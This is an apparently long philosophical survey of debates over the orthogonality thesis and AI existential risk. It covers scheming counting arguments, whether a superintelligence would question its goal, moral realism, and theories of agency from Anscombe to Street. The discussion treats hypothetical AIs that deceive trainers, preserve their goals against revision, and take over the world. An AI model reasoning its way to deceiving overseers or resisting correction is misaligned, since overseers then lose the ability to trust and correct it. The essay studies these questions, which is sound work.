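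Byrnes also pointed out that a network that has learned the wrong rule for addition will usually get some training examples wrong, but a capable schemer will give the right answers whatever its goals are, because that is the best way to achieve them. Good performance in training therefore rules out very few goals. This reply assumes that the AI can already deceive people and plan far ahead. Byrnes accepted that if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, counting adds almost nothing. He also accepted that deception takes extra computation, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this makes scheming somewhat less likely.

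Another commenter, defending the counting argument, said that under any reasonable weighting the results we don't want vastly outweigh the ones we do. A sceptic asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image recognition, or chatbots that follow instructions in languages their instruction training never used. The sceptic also mentioned a game-playing AI that learned to run to the right, where the coin always was, instead of learning to collect the coin. The fault went away when researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games. The defender has to explain why training would fail for goals when it works so well for these tasks.

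MIRI's explanation relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only to pass on their genes, and it gave us a taste for sugar and fat that served this purpose until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AIs similar stand-ins for what the designers wanted, and expects greater intelligence to open up new ways of satisfying them. A critical essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer this analogy in place of evidence when they argue that AIs will have alien preferences. The pessimists need the premise that training leaves an AI's final goals open among many that fit the same good behaviour, and that most of the probability falls on goals that would lead a powerful agent to destroy us. It isn't enough for most goals to differ from human values, because some goals that differ, such as making 100 paperclips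 tonight, would lead an AI to leave us alone.

The optimists also have to assume either that an AI's good behaviour in training will carry over to a situation in which it could really take over the world, or that designers will find a way to check its goals before it gets there. Networks generalise well to new examples that resemble the old ones, but no training example would have contained that situation. MIRI compares testing an AI beforehand to testing a candidate for high office by giving them absolute power in a board game while they know you are watching.

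## Would a superintelligence question its own goal?

People sometimes step back from what they are doing and ask whether it is worth doing. Someone who grew up counting grains of sand might question it and take up something else. A superintelligence exceeds people in virtually every intellectual skill, so it ought to be at least as good at questioning what it does. Müller and Cannon think the argument for existential risk fails for that reason.

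Müller and Cannon reduce the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which is like the human kind but much greater and would let a machine escape our control. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal without examining that goal. Because the word changes meaning, the premises can't be combined into a valid argument. Müller and Cannon add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence wouldn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part, and the rest of the machine's mind could still find fault with its goal.

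### One meaning for both premises

The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing in both premises, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence, a superintelligence can reflect on its goals. People do this when two goals conflict and they must decide which matters more, and sometimes they reach an ethical insight and live differently afterwards. Müller and Cannon list four claims a defender of the orthogonality thesis could make about a superintelligence: that it couldn't reflect on its goals, that it could but wouldn't, that it would never revise a goal after reflecting on it, or that it would revise the goal but not act on the new one. They reject all four because human beings do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. The human example shows that an intelligent agent can change its goals, but this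 doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that some possible intelligent agent would not. Defenders still need to explain why a machine would differ from us in this respect.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the problem lies in the claim about control. Superhuman game programs such as AlphaZero are no threat, because they deal only with the game. A chess machine becomes dangerous when, as Omohundro imagined, it realises that it would win more often with more computing power, a secure electricity supply or no living opponents. To realise this, it has to look beyond chess moves to the wider situation, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has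 remarked that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. If a machine can work that out, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also ask whether its goal is good.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved version of a program that plays Go. People who accept the risk argument expect this machine to be able to think that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that dominating the world or killing all humans would help. But they seem to assume that it can't have ten other thoughts, including that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, that world domination may cause suffering and violate rights, that stabbing people hurts them and is best avoided, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and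 Cannon find the distinction between the two lists arbitrary. They conclude that no kind of intelligence is both general enough to threaten our existence and too narrow to question its own goal, though they add that purely instrumental AI could still do very great damage and that they "could well be wrong somewhere".

One of the ten thoughts, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, seems to be on the wrong list. An agent could believe it for purely instrumental reasons, because an agent with conflicting goals keeps undoing its own work. The line between the other nine may not be arbitrary. The machine can judge a means by whether it serves its goal, so it would count bribery as good if it led to more wins. But it would need some other standard to judge the goal itself, and it isn't obvious where a machine with only one goal would get one.

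This difficulty is easy to miss in the human examples because people have many goals. Müller and Cannon mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, but that adult already cares about both winning and the child's enjoyment. Their general, who may give up a battle to win the war, takes a wider view of the means but keeps the same goal.

### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

Häggström replies by taking a position on each of the four claims that Müller and Cannon reject.

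He agrees with them that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since humans can and it outdoes humans by definition. He also agrees that it would act on any goal it revised, because he uses "goal" to mean whatever an AI acts to achieve. If it decided in favour of ecosystems but went on making paperclips, its goal would still be paperclips.

Häggström is less sure whether a superintelligence would choose to reflect on its final goal. It would think about its instrumental goals constantly, because it has to choose them well to get anything done. People think about their final goals more than other animals do, so perhaps a superintelligence would do so even more, but Häggström calls this extrapolating "wildly" and suspects the answer depends on how people design the machine.

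His real disagreement with Müller and Cannon is about revision. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion for "better". It has not changed its goal yet, so the criterion it has is the number of paperclips. With some invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| | Paperclips | Ecosystems preserved |
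|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to the ecosystem goal | 10 | 500 |

The machine can fill in both columns accurately, and it may know more about ecosystems than any biologist. But only the paperclip column counts in its decision, so it keeps its goal. This is the mechanism behind goal-content integrity, one of Bostrom's five convergent goals. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) defends the orthogonality thesis in the same way. In a summary of the paper, Dung gives the example of someone who wants their football team to win. They have a reason to keep that wish, because without it they might join the other side.

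The same mechanism can lead the machine to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a much more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the ecosystem goal. The captor can read the captive's source code, so it would notice if the captive only pretended to obey. If the captive refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The captive works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

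It would also have to decide whether to believe the offer. Suppose the captor is telling the truth with probability p, and is otherwise bluffing about both the threat and the heap. Suppose also that the captive could make 10¹⁸ paperclips by itself if it refused and the captor was bluffing. Then the expected numbers of paperclips are:

obeying = p × 10¹⁷

refusing = (1 − p) × 10¹⁸

Obeying is better only if p is more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The captive may end up devoted to ecosystems, but it never considers whether ecosystems are valuable. (Häggström notes that the example works on the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not on functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory designed partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.)

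### Other reasons to change a goal

Bostrom had already listed four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. Others may be able to see its goals and refuse to deal with it unless those goals are trustworthy. They may also have preferences about its goals, and the agent could have reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts out of compassion. Finally, part of its utility function may take up so much memory, and affect its decisions so rarely, that deleting that part is worthwhile.

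Miller and colleagues illustrate the case of trustworthiness with a game between a machine and a person, Alice, who can be nice or mean. The machine promises Alice a reward for being nice. It gains 10 points if she is nice and loses 3 if it gives her the reward. Once she has been nice, the machine does best by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the machine gets nothing. If the machine first gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, and Alice can see that it has done so, she is nice and the machine ends up with 7 points, measured by its original goal.

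Miller and colleagues suggest that if many machines of similar power competed so fiercely that a small disadvantage was fatal, each might give up nearly all of its original goal, and they could all end up with almost the same one. Critics of the orthogonality thesis also often predict that intelligent machines will converge on the same goals, but here the machines would converge on whatever helped them survive among rivals, which need not be moral.

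In each of these cases, the agent uses its present goals to decide whether to change them. Müller and Cannon consider a different case, in which an agent discovers that its goal was never worth pursuing. People sometimes seem to do this, although Bostrom offers other explanations of why human goals drift. Often we don't know exactly what our final goals are, so when we seem to change a goal, we may be learning something about ourselves. We may also change our goals to remove an inconsistency, or because we have a goal that requires us to change. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one and expect to love it for its own sake, because they want to become a person who loves somebody in that way.

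### Does the reply assume what it defends?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips by some more fundamental measure, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, and then pursue that.

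A goal can contain such a condition. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the agent learns which is the case, it changes what it is trying to do but not its utility function. But if we may add conditions to a goal afterwards, we can describe any change of final goal as the result of following an unchanged conditional goal, and no behaviour could show that a machine had revised its final goal. Lindenfors could then rephrase his question to ask why a superintelligence should have the plain goal of making paperclips and not the conditional one, and the mechanism doesn't explain that.

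Häggström admits "a bit of circularity" in his answer to Lindenfors because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending.

Müller and Cannon claim that no intelligence could be broad enough to threaten us and still leave its goal alone. To refute this, Häggström only needs to describe such an intelligence coherently, and he does. His machine can think about anything, but it judges every option by a fixed standard. This description is much less useful for predicting what a real machine would do, because it assumes a division between means and ends and explains only why a machine built that way would keep that division. Engineers might build machines with no fixed standard, or with several that conflict.

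People don't seem to have this structure, and both defenders try to explain why a machine might differ from us. Häggström suggests that our flexibility comes from confusion. We don't know what our final goals are, or even whether we have any, so we try out one after another and are easily influenced. A superintelligence, in his view, would know what it wanted. He thinks the nearest human equivalent is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The example is awkward because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and a paperclip maximiser would have no such wish.

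Dung proposes treating basic biological drives as people's final goals. We don't give up our wish to eat or breathe, and even a hunger striker still wants food, so in this respect we would resemble the machine. But on this view people care about everything else, including their children's welfare, only as a means to satisfying such drives, which is hard to believe. Dung also suggests, more modestly, that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans, because present training methods seem to fix an AI's goals separately from its reasoning.

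### Moral truths that would move the machine

Häggström also answers the Go example by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a machine. The machine can consider whether the thought is true or, in the stronger sense, conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, including whether killing everyone has negative utility. But greater intelligence makes some conclusions less accessible, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligent agents are better at rejecting falsehoods. To a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If killing everyone would leave the number of wins unchanged, it has no negative utility, and the machine rejects the thought because it is false.

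Here the meaning of "utility" depends on the machine's own goal, which is hardly what Müller and Cannon intended. Häggström therefore tries meanings that are independent of that goal. The thought might be that killing everyone would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could accept either statement and reply that it cares about winning at Go.

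Müller and Cannon suspect that this view rests on relativism. If one goal is as good as any other, nobody can usefully reflect on goals, and the orthogonality thesis would hold even for general intelligence. But then anyone who warns of existential risk would mean only that extinction is bad by their own ethics, and they could not discuss whether another ethics is better. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is sceptical of moral realism, the belief in objective moral truths, but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

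He accepts that moral realism could defeat his argument if two other views were also true. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), a paper of his, had already treated moral realism as a possible weakness in the theory. The reasoning is a more precise form of the objection that Bostrom used Hume to answer:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
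3. Whoever sincerely judges that an act is right is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". His version has a stronger third premise, that a sufficiently intelligent agent who knows what is right is compelled to do it. Compulsion is needed because a machine that felt only slightly reluctant to kill everyone might do it anyway. He remarks on how benign such a universe would be, since its laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter will work for the good.

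Philosophers take the individual premises seriously. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2020) collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Dung quotes the results for specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. Among these specialists, 65.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.9 per cent towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41.2 per cent favoured internalism, the view in the third premise, and 44.8 per cent favoured externalism, its denial. Philosophers in general were just as divided on motivation, with 41.0 per cent of 1,429 respondents favouring internalism and 39.3 per cent externalism (PhilPapers, *Moral motivation*, 2020).

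If the two opinions were independent among the specialists, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.654 × 0.412). The real figure is probably lower, because moral realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than others to be externalists. The survey had no question about whether people can know moral truths, but Dung says few philosophers now doubt that people could know them if they exist.

### The professor who doesn't care

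Dung accepts the third premise for the sake of argument but denies that it would protect us. Philosophers have long argued about amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but have no wish to act on it. An amoralist might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice. A strong internalist has to say that this professor never sincerely judges an act to be right. But internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor uses moral words without fully meaning them, or reports only what other people call "right".

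On this account, internalism is about when we may describe someone as making a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict that clever agents will behave well. It doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. It implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

A realist can answer that Dung keeps the third premise by giving up the second. If the machine's moral judgements aren't genuine, then it doesn't know that killing is wrong, although a superintelligence was supposed to discover every knowable moral truth. Dung replies that the machine can answer every moral question correctly and falls short only because the answers don't motivate it, which has nothing to do with its intelligence. The realist could insist that being motivated is part of understanding and therefore part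 of intelligence, but an amoral machine would plan just as well if we stopped calling it intelligent.

Many internalists hold the weaker view that a moral judgement motivates anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence need not be psychologically normal. It would be practically rational if that takes only skill at choosing means to its goals, but it might not be if that takes more. Some philosophers in Kant's tradition, such as Christine Korsgaard, doubt that an agent could have this skill without any other kind of practical rationality.

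Müller and Cannon consider rescuing the risk argument by assuming a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation. They ask whether such a machine is possible and whether a superintelligence without any motivation would be dangerous. The second worry seems misplaced, since a paperclip maximiser is motivated and lacks only moral motivation. They also say that anyone who makes this assumption no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. Dung would say that the thesis has only ever meant this. It separates intelligence from final goals, so a machine could be the world's best moral reasoner without having morality among its goals.

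### Could the moral part be left out?

Bostrom argued that even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could lack the ability to grasp them and still plan superbly, much as a colour-blind physicist can know all about light. The machine would still count as a superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition requires it to excel only in "virtually" all domains.

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that the moral faculty may be inseparable from the rest of the mind. He explores a possible "root connection" between becoming responsive to evidence and becoming responsive to the ethical features of a situation. If this connection exists, engineers could not easily remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Railton gives reasons to think that ethical learning would normally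 come with other kinds of learning, though he doesn't claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible.

Some of Railton's reasons concern how children learn. An infant depends on other people more than on anything else around it, so to predict its world it has to model their minds. At first it may use its own mind as a guide, but it predicts better once it represents other people's motives and beliefs as different from its own. It also learns whom to trust by watching how people treat third parties. By the age of three or four, children question rules from authority figures if they think the rules are unfair or cause inappropriate harm. Railton suggests that children learn all this with general-purpose methods, much as they may learn grammar, and that artificial systems could do the same.

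Railton also cites research finding that psychopaths, despite their popular image as cold and brilliant, have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves, and find it hard to stick to long-term plans. This is weak evidence about machines, since a single fault in a human brain may damage two abilities that don't depend on each other. He also notes that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and succeed for a long time by exploiting others.

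His answer to the Machiavellians is that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one. In trust games, where one player hands over money and hopes that the other will return some of it, Machiavellians are more likely to play the selfish strategy that economists call rational. No known human community mostly plays that way, and those that cooperate most effectively depart from it the furthest. Similarly, self-driving cars would learn much faster by sharing their data than by each keeping its own for an advantage over the others. This may well be true, but a thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser would have good reason to share data with one another, because they all have the same goal. They could form an excellent scientific community without caring about anyone outside it.

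Dung objects that Railton connects intelligence to moral ability, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. This is a little unfair, because Railton defines ethical sensitivity as a capacity both to detect ethical features and to respond to them appropriately. If general intelligence brought both abilities, most superintelligences would behave well. But his evidence is better for detection than for response. He says a machine could have something like empathy without human feelings if it skilfully modelled people's inner states and gave their goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. Any good planner that deals with people needs the modelling, but he has not shown that it needs to give their goals any weight of their own. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar but broader claim, that intelligence which evolved is value-laden by nature, but an engineered mind need not share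 that history.

### Possible, but not easy

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), written while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. He rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. Intelligence and goals can diverge, as they do in a brilliant person who has mastered philosophy and science and now cares mostly about heroin, but Aaronson thinks somebody usually has to make an effort to separate them. He finds it odd that a machine would learn more moral philosophy than any human in order to deceive us, yet never use it to question its own directive.

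He also thinks that anyone who accepts the practical version must stop regarding education as a way to make people better. On that version, we should prefer people who don't share our values to be ignorant. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and he partly credits it for the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He describes the Second World War as a test of the thesis, because the more moral side attracted the better scientists and won partly for that reason.

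The war is a poor test of whether intelligence leads to better values, because many of the scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish and the Nazis left them no choice of side. His point about education is better, but learning may improve people without improving every possible mind. A reader whom a novel turns against slavery already had some sympathy, which the paperclip maximiser lacks by definition.

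Aaronson could reply that nobody is likely to build a machine that fits that stipulation. He doubts that powerful AIs will single-mindedly pursue one goal, since neither people nor ChatGPT do, and he thinks their goals may be partial or malleable. He is "just enough of a moral realist" to think that a machine would not harvest our blood for iron if one of its goals was to pursue and apply wisdom. Häggström's mechanism would not apply to such a machine, because the machine would already have a standard by which to criticise its other goals. But people would have to give the machine that goal, or training would have to produce it, so Aaronson's optimism depends on how people make the machine as well as on how intelligent it is. He put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent.

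### What each side has to show

According to Dung, critics of the thesis have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. It isn't enough to show that a superintelligence would understand morality or could reconsider its goals if it wanted to. Railton's entanglement claim comes closest to meeting this requirement, if he can extend it from detecting ethical features to caring about them.

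Defenders who want to predict that a machine will keep its goal have to show that it has a stable goal to begin with, without making this true by definition. At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the AI revises it. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, or the point might never settle. With a moderate number, designers couldn't give a machine whatever goal they liked, but they could try to start it with a goal that would drift towards an acceptable one.

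The risk argument doesn't require settling this first. Häggström points out that its conclusion is about a probability, so a chance that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false, and gives the Tall Order a 20 per cent chance of being true. If a moral machine would be harmless, the overall risk is 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent.

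Critics who rely on moral truth therefore also have to show that the true morality would have the machine keep us alive. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though extinction might not involve harming anyone. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would use ours as raw material. If designers could still choose the machine's values, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which it would convert almost all of the accessible universe but set aside a small preserve for us, such as the Milky Way.

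## Does an agent with a bare, arbitrary goal make sense as an agent?

Häggström's paperclip maximiser can work out what any plan would do to the number of paperclips, but it can't say what is good about paperclips, only that it wants them. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can want something in this way, or that anyone who did would have no reason to pursue it. If they are right, people who guess the machine's next move by asking what they would do in its place may be imagining an agent that isn't there. The works that make this case, and the best-known work against it, came out between 1957 and 2009. They discuss human beings, including some very odd ones, rather than AI, so applying their arguments to machines is a further step.

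### A saucer of mud

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, questions the idea that a person can want anything whatever. She suggests telling someone "I want a saucer of mud." The listener will probably ask what it is for. Suppose the speaker replies that it isn't for anything and he just wants it. A listener who takes him seriously will try to find out what attracts him to it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or he finds it delightful, or he wants something to call his own. If the speaker rejects every suggestion and explains that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, Anscombe calls his answer "fair nonsense".

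The listener is looking for a "desirability characterisation", a description that shows what the person who wants the thing sees as good about it. If the man says he loves the smell of river mud, the listener may think him strange but doesn't need to ask what the smell is for.

*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) explains that the man can be wrong about the mud and still make sense, so long as the quality he believes it has is a real form of good. That good need not be moral. When Milton's Satan says "Evil be thou my good", Anscombe asks what is good about evil. She answers for him that defiance keeps his will free, which makes even Satan intelligible. She also allows people to act for no particular reason, as they do when they doodle. But if a man collected every green book in his house, spread them carefully over the roof and said he did it for no particular reason, we would know what his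 words meant but not what he could mean by saying them there. The paperclip maximiser is like this man, but on an enormous scale.

Anscombe's account of wanting gives only partial support to the idea that a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips. She thinks the most primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, and she imagines a man who fetches objects, keeps them near him and fights off anyone who tries to take them. He may be an idiot, she says, but he recognisably wants them. A paperclip maximiser would do all of that. But she accepts that the man wants the objects because we can see him as wanting possessions, which is a familiar human wish. That reason doesn't apply to the maximiser, which doesn't care who owns the paperclips or whether it ever sees them.

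Many philosophers reject Anscombe's requirement that people see some good in what they do intentionally. Frey (2023) reports that critics think people commonly act intentionally without seeing any such good. Anscombe also held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and many of her admirers accept only one of these two requirements. Frey replies that in Anscombe's theory each requirement depends on the other. If so, someone who rejects the first can't keep the rest of Anscombe's account of agency.

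### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn made a related point about reasons in his essay "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993). He imagines being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do this to hear music, news or anything else, or for any other purpose. Quinn cannot see how this state gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio, including when doing so has no downside.

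Quinn is arguing against a popular theory about reasons. On this theory, a desire is a state that, together with our beliefs, gets us to act, and we have reason to do whatever satisfies our desires. The radio state fits that definition as well as a love of music does, so it should also give the man reasons to act. Quinn thinks it doesn't, because the man sees nothing good about a radio being on. Ordinary desires, Quinn thinks, justify what we do only because they involve seeing something as good.

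A defender of the theory can say that Quinn's example leaves out too much, since the radio man takes no pleasure in his work and feels no disappointment when a radio is broken. With those feelings, he would be an eccentric hobbyist, and it would be much less obvious that he has no reason to carry on. But Quinn could answer that the pleasure now supplies the reason, because pleasure is a good.

The radio man is also a poor planner. He turns on the radios he comes across, whereas a radio maximiser would build new ones and stop people from turning them off. Planning would make him far more successful, but on Quinn's view it would give him no more reason to turn on radios, because a well-organised campaign to turn on a million has as little point as turning on one. We could write down a utility function for him that gives one point to each radio playing. That would describe which outcomes he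 works towards, but we still wouldn't know whether he has any reason to work towards them.

### Why take the means to an end?

Most philosophers agree that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but disagree about whether it requires anything more, such as being moral. In her 1997 essay *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard asks why reason requires even that much. Her question bears on Bostrom's division, which assumes that an agent can be skilled at choosing means whatever its ends are.

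Korsgaard argues that a rule can guide people only if they can break it. In her example, Howard is in his thirties and will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now, but he refuses them because he has a horror of needles. He seems to break the rule that people should take the means to their ends. But if his end is simply whatever he wants most, and his behaviour shows what that is, then his end is to avoid needles, and refusing the injections is an excellent means to it. On this account nobody can break the rule, since every apparent breach reveals a different end.

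People can still get their facts wrong, which is a different kind of failure. *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) describes someone who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar that she thinks is vodka. Her action makes sense from her point of view.

So if people can break the rule, their ends must be something other than their strongest desires. Korsgaard says people's ends are what they *will*. To will an end is to set yourself to bring it about, which includes setting yourself to use the means. Someone who wills to be fit, rather than just wishing for it, fails by his own standard if he never exercises.

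He will also want to stay in bed some mornings. Korsgaard thinks that to remain committed he must be able to give himself a better reason to get up than "I wanted this yesterday". He has to regard being fit as worth the trouble. People can therefore be guided by the rule about means only if they think they have reason to pursue their ends. She concludes that there can be no requirement to take the means unless there are also requirements about which ends to adopt, and that it is incoherent to hold that reason requires only means-end reasoning.

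Korsgaard thinks both main traditions fail to explain the rule. Rationalists can't explain how it moves anyone to act, and empiricists such as Hume can't explain how anyone can be guided by it, as opposed to merely behaving in a way that fits it.

Korsgaard considers a possible exception, a "heroic existentialist" who picks an end without thinking there is anything good about it and then sticks to it by an effort of will. She doubts that such a person could exist. Even if one could, she says, they would have to think that choosing the end created a reason to pursue it.

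### Burning the roommate's books

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, thinks that people sometimes choose to pursue ends they don't endorse. In a spiteful mood, he might resolve to burn all his roommate's books without believing that this is at all good. He could still do it well or badly, and forgetting the cookbooks in the kitchen would be doing it badly. If asked why he kept going, he could say only that he had resolved to do it. Similarly, someone who decides, against his better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight may show great intelligence in finding the one shop that sells it. Wallace calls this skill "cleverness" and counts it as a genuine form of instrumental rationality.

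He treats the rule about means as a demand for consistency, which explains how it can apply to such people. If you intend to drink rum tonight and believe that you must go to the shop to get it, you can satisfy the rule by going to the shop or by giving up the rum. The rule forbids only keeping the intention while refusing to go. It doesn't imply that you have any reason to buy rum. Logic works the same way. If you believe that it has rained, and that rain always floods the cellar, consistency doesn't require you to believe that the cellar is flooded, because you may do better to stop believing that it rained.

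Donald Hubin defends the Humean side differently in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001). He takes the Humean theory of reasons to be a way of assessing people's actions from their own point of view, so it doesn't need a further principle about which ends everyone should have.

Wallace also distinguishes believing from choosing. It is paradoxical to say "it's raining, but I don't believe it", because believing something commits you to its truth, but you can say "I really ought to work, but I'm going to watch television" without paradox. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a strange goal need not damage a mind the way a strange belief about arithmetic would.

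Wallace concedes to Korsgaard that our intentions are a poor basis for long-term plans when we ourselves disapprove of them. Someone who sees nothing to be said for burning books will almost certainly stop when he gets interested in a football match on television. This gives us little reason to expect a paperclip maximiser to lose interest in paperclips, even if it saw no point in them. The book-burner stops because his anger has faded and something else interests him more, whereas the maximiser has no other interests.

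Wallace's examples also differ from the machine in that the ends still appeal to the people pursuing them. He thinks anger makes burning the books *seem* attractive, even to someone who knows that it isn't, and that something similar happens whenever people act against their better judgement. So he has shown that people can cleverly pursue ends they think worthless, but not that they can pursue ends that don't appeal to them at all.

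### A bad agent or no agent

If Korsgaard is right, the paperclip maximiser can follow the rule about taking the means to its ends, provided it treats paperclips as worth pursuing. She also argues that anyone who chooses anything is thereby committed to complying with the moral law, an argument Wallace calls "extremely ambitious". If this argument succeeds, the machine is committed too. But Korsgaard insists that whoever is subject to a rule must be able to break it, so the argument would show that the machine was acting wrongly without showing that it would stop.

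If instead the machine doesn't treat paperclips as worth pursuing, it isn't following the rule, however well its behaviour fits the rule. Korsgaard compares this to the difference between jumping off a cliff and being made to fall off it. She has in mind an agent who can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. In *The Kantian's Desire*, Pendlebury defends this picture against critics who say that it turns desires into alien objects with no bearing on what we should do. He replies that reason can give a desire its importance even if the desire didn't come from reason. A maximiser that never steps back has only the desire, or something like it, and Korsgaard would have grounds for saying that it is not an agent, even though it would make just as many paperclips.

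(Its reliability is not what disqualifies it. For Kant, whom Korsgaard follows, the word "ought" is addressed to wills that might not comply. A will that always complied would have no use for the word, but would not be any less rational.)

It may be impossible to tell which of these descriptions fits a given machine. Korsgaard holds that self-determination separates actions from mere events, and she calls its nature one of the deepest problems of philosophy. The essays don't offer a test for it that an engineer could run. But the argument about existential risk doesn't depend on which description is correct, since the machine builds the factories in both cases.

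Bostrom grants that we can ask whether a machine's behaviour is justified, but warns that such questions should not make us overlook systems that fail the philosophers' tests and are still very powerful. He also allows that a superintelligence might not be fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

The risk argument requires only that the system be *effective*. A system is effective at producing an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of interference. A thermostat is effective at keeping a room at 20 degrees. If someone opens a window, it turns the heating up, and we can predict the temperature without believing that the thermostat has a reason to prefer 20 degrees. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be effective at producing paperclips in nearly any circumstances, even if people tried to stop it.

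Korsgaard describes the kind of "ought" that remains. We say that someone with toothache ought to see a dentist, and that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. The first "ought" is a recommendation and the second is a forecast. She objects to theories of reason that turn every recommendation into a forecast, because people also predictably do things that reason doesn't require. If we could predict that people would cry and stamp their feet whenever anyone criticised them, it wouldn't follow that they ought to. Her objection is serious for a theory of what people should do, but Bostrom needs only the forecast when he says that a machine would have an instrumental reason to acquire resources.

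### Caligula and the grass-counter

On Sharon Street's view, a machine with an arbitrary goal would still have reasons to pursue it. "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly. One lives to count blades of grass and another to clasp his hands. The most disturbing, borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs or conflicting wishes, and however long he thought about his life, he would find nothing in it to correct.

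Philosophers usually describe such characters in a sentence and invite us to agree that they are irrational. Street thinks the intuition is strong only because the descriptions are so thin. Once we imagine in detail what it would be like to be one of these people, they begin to look less like failed versions of ourselves and more like a different form of life. In her view, people's reasons depend on what they already value, and reason alone doesn't supply a starting point, so a Caligula who values torture has reason to torture.

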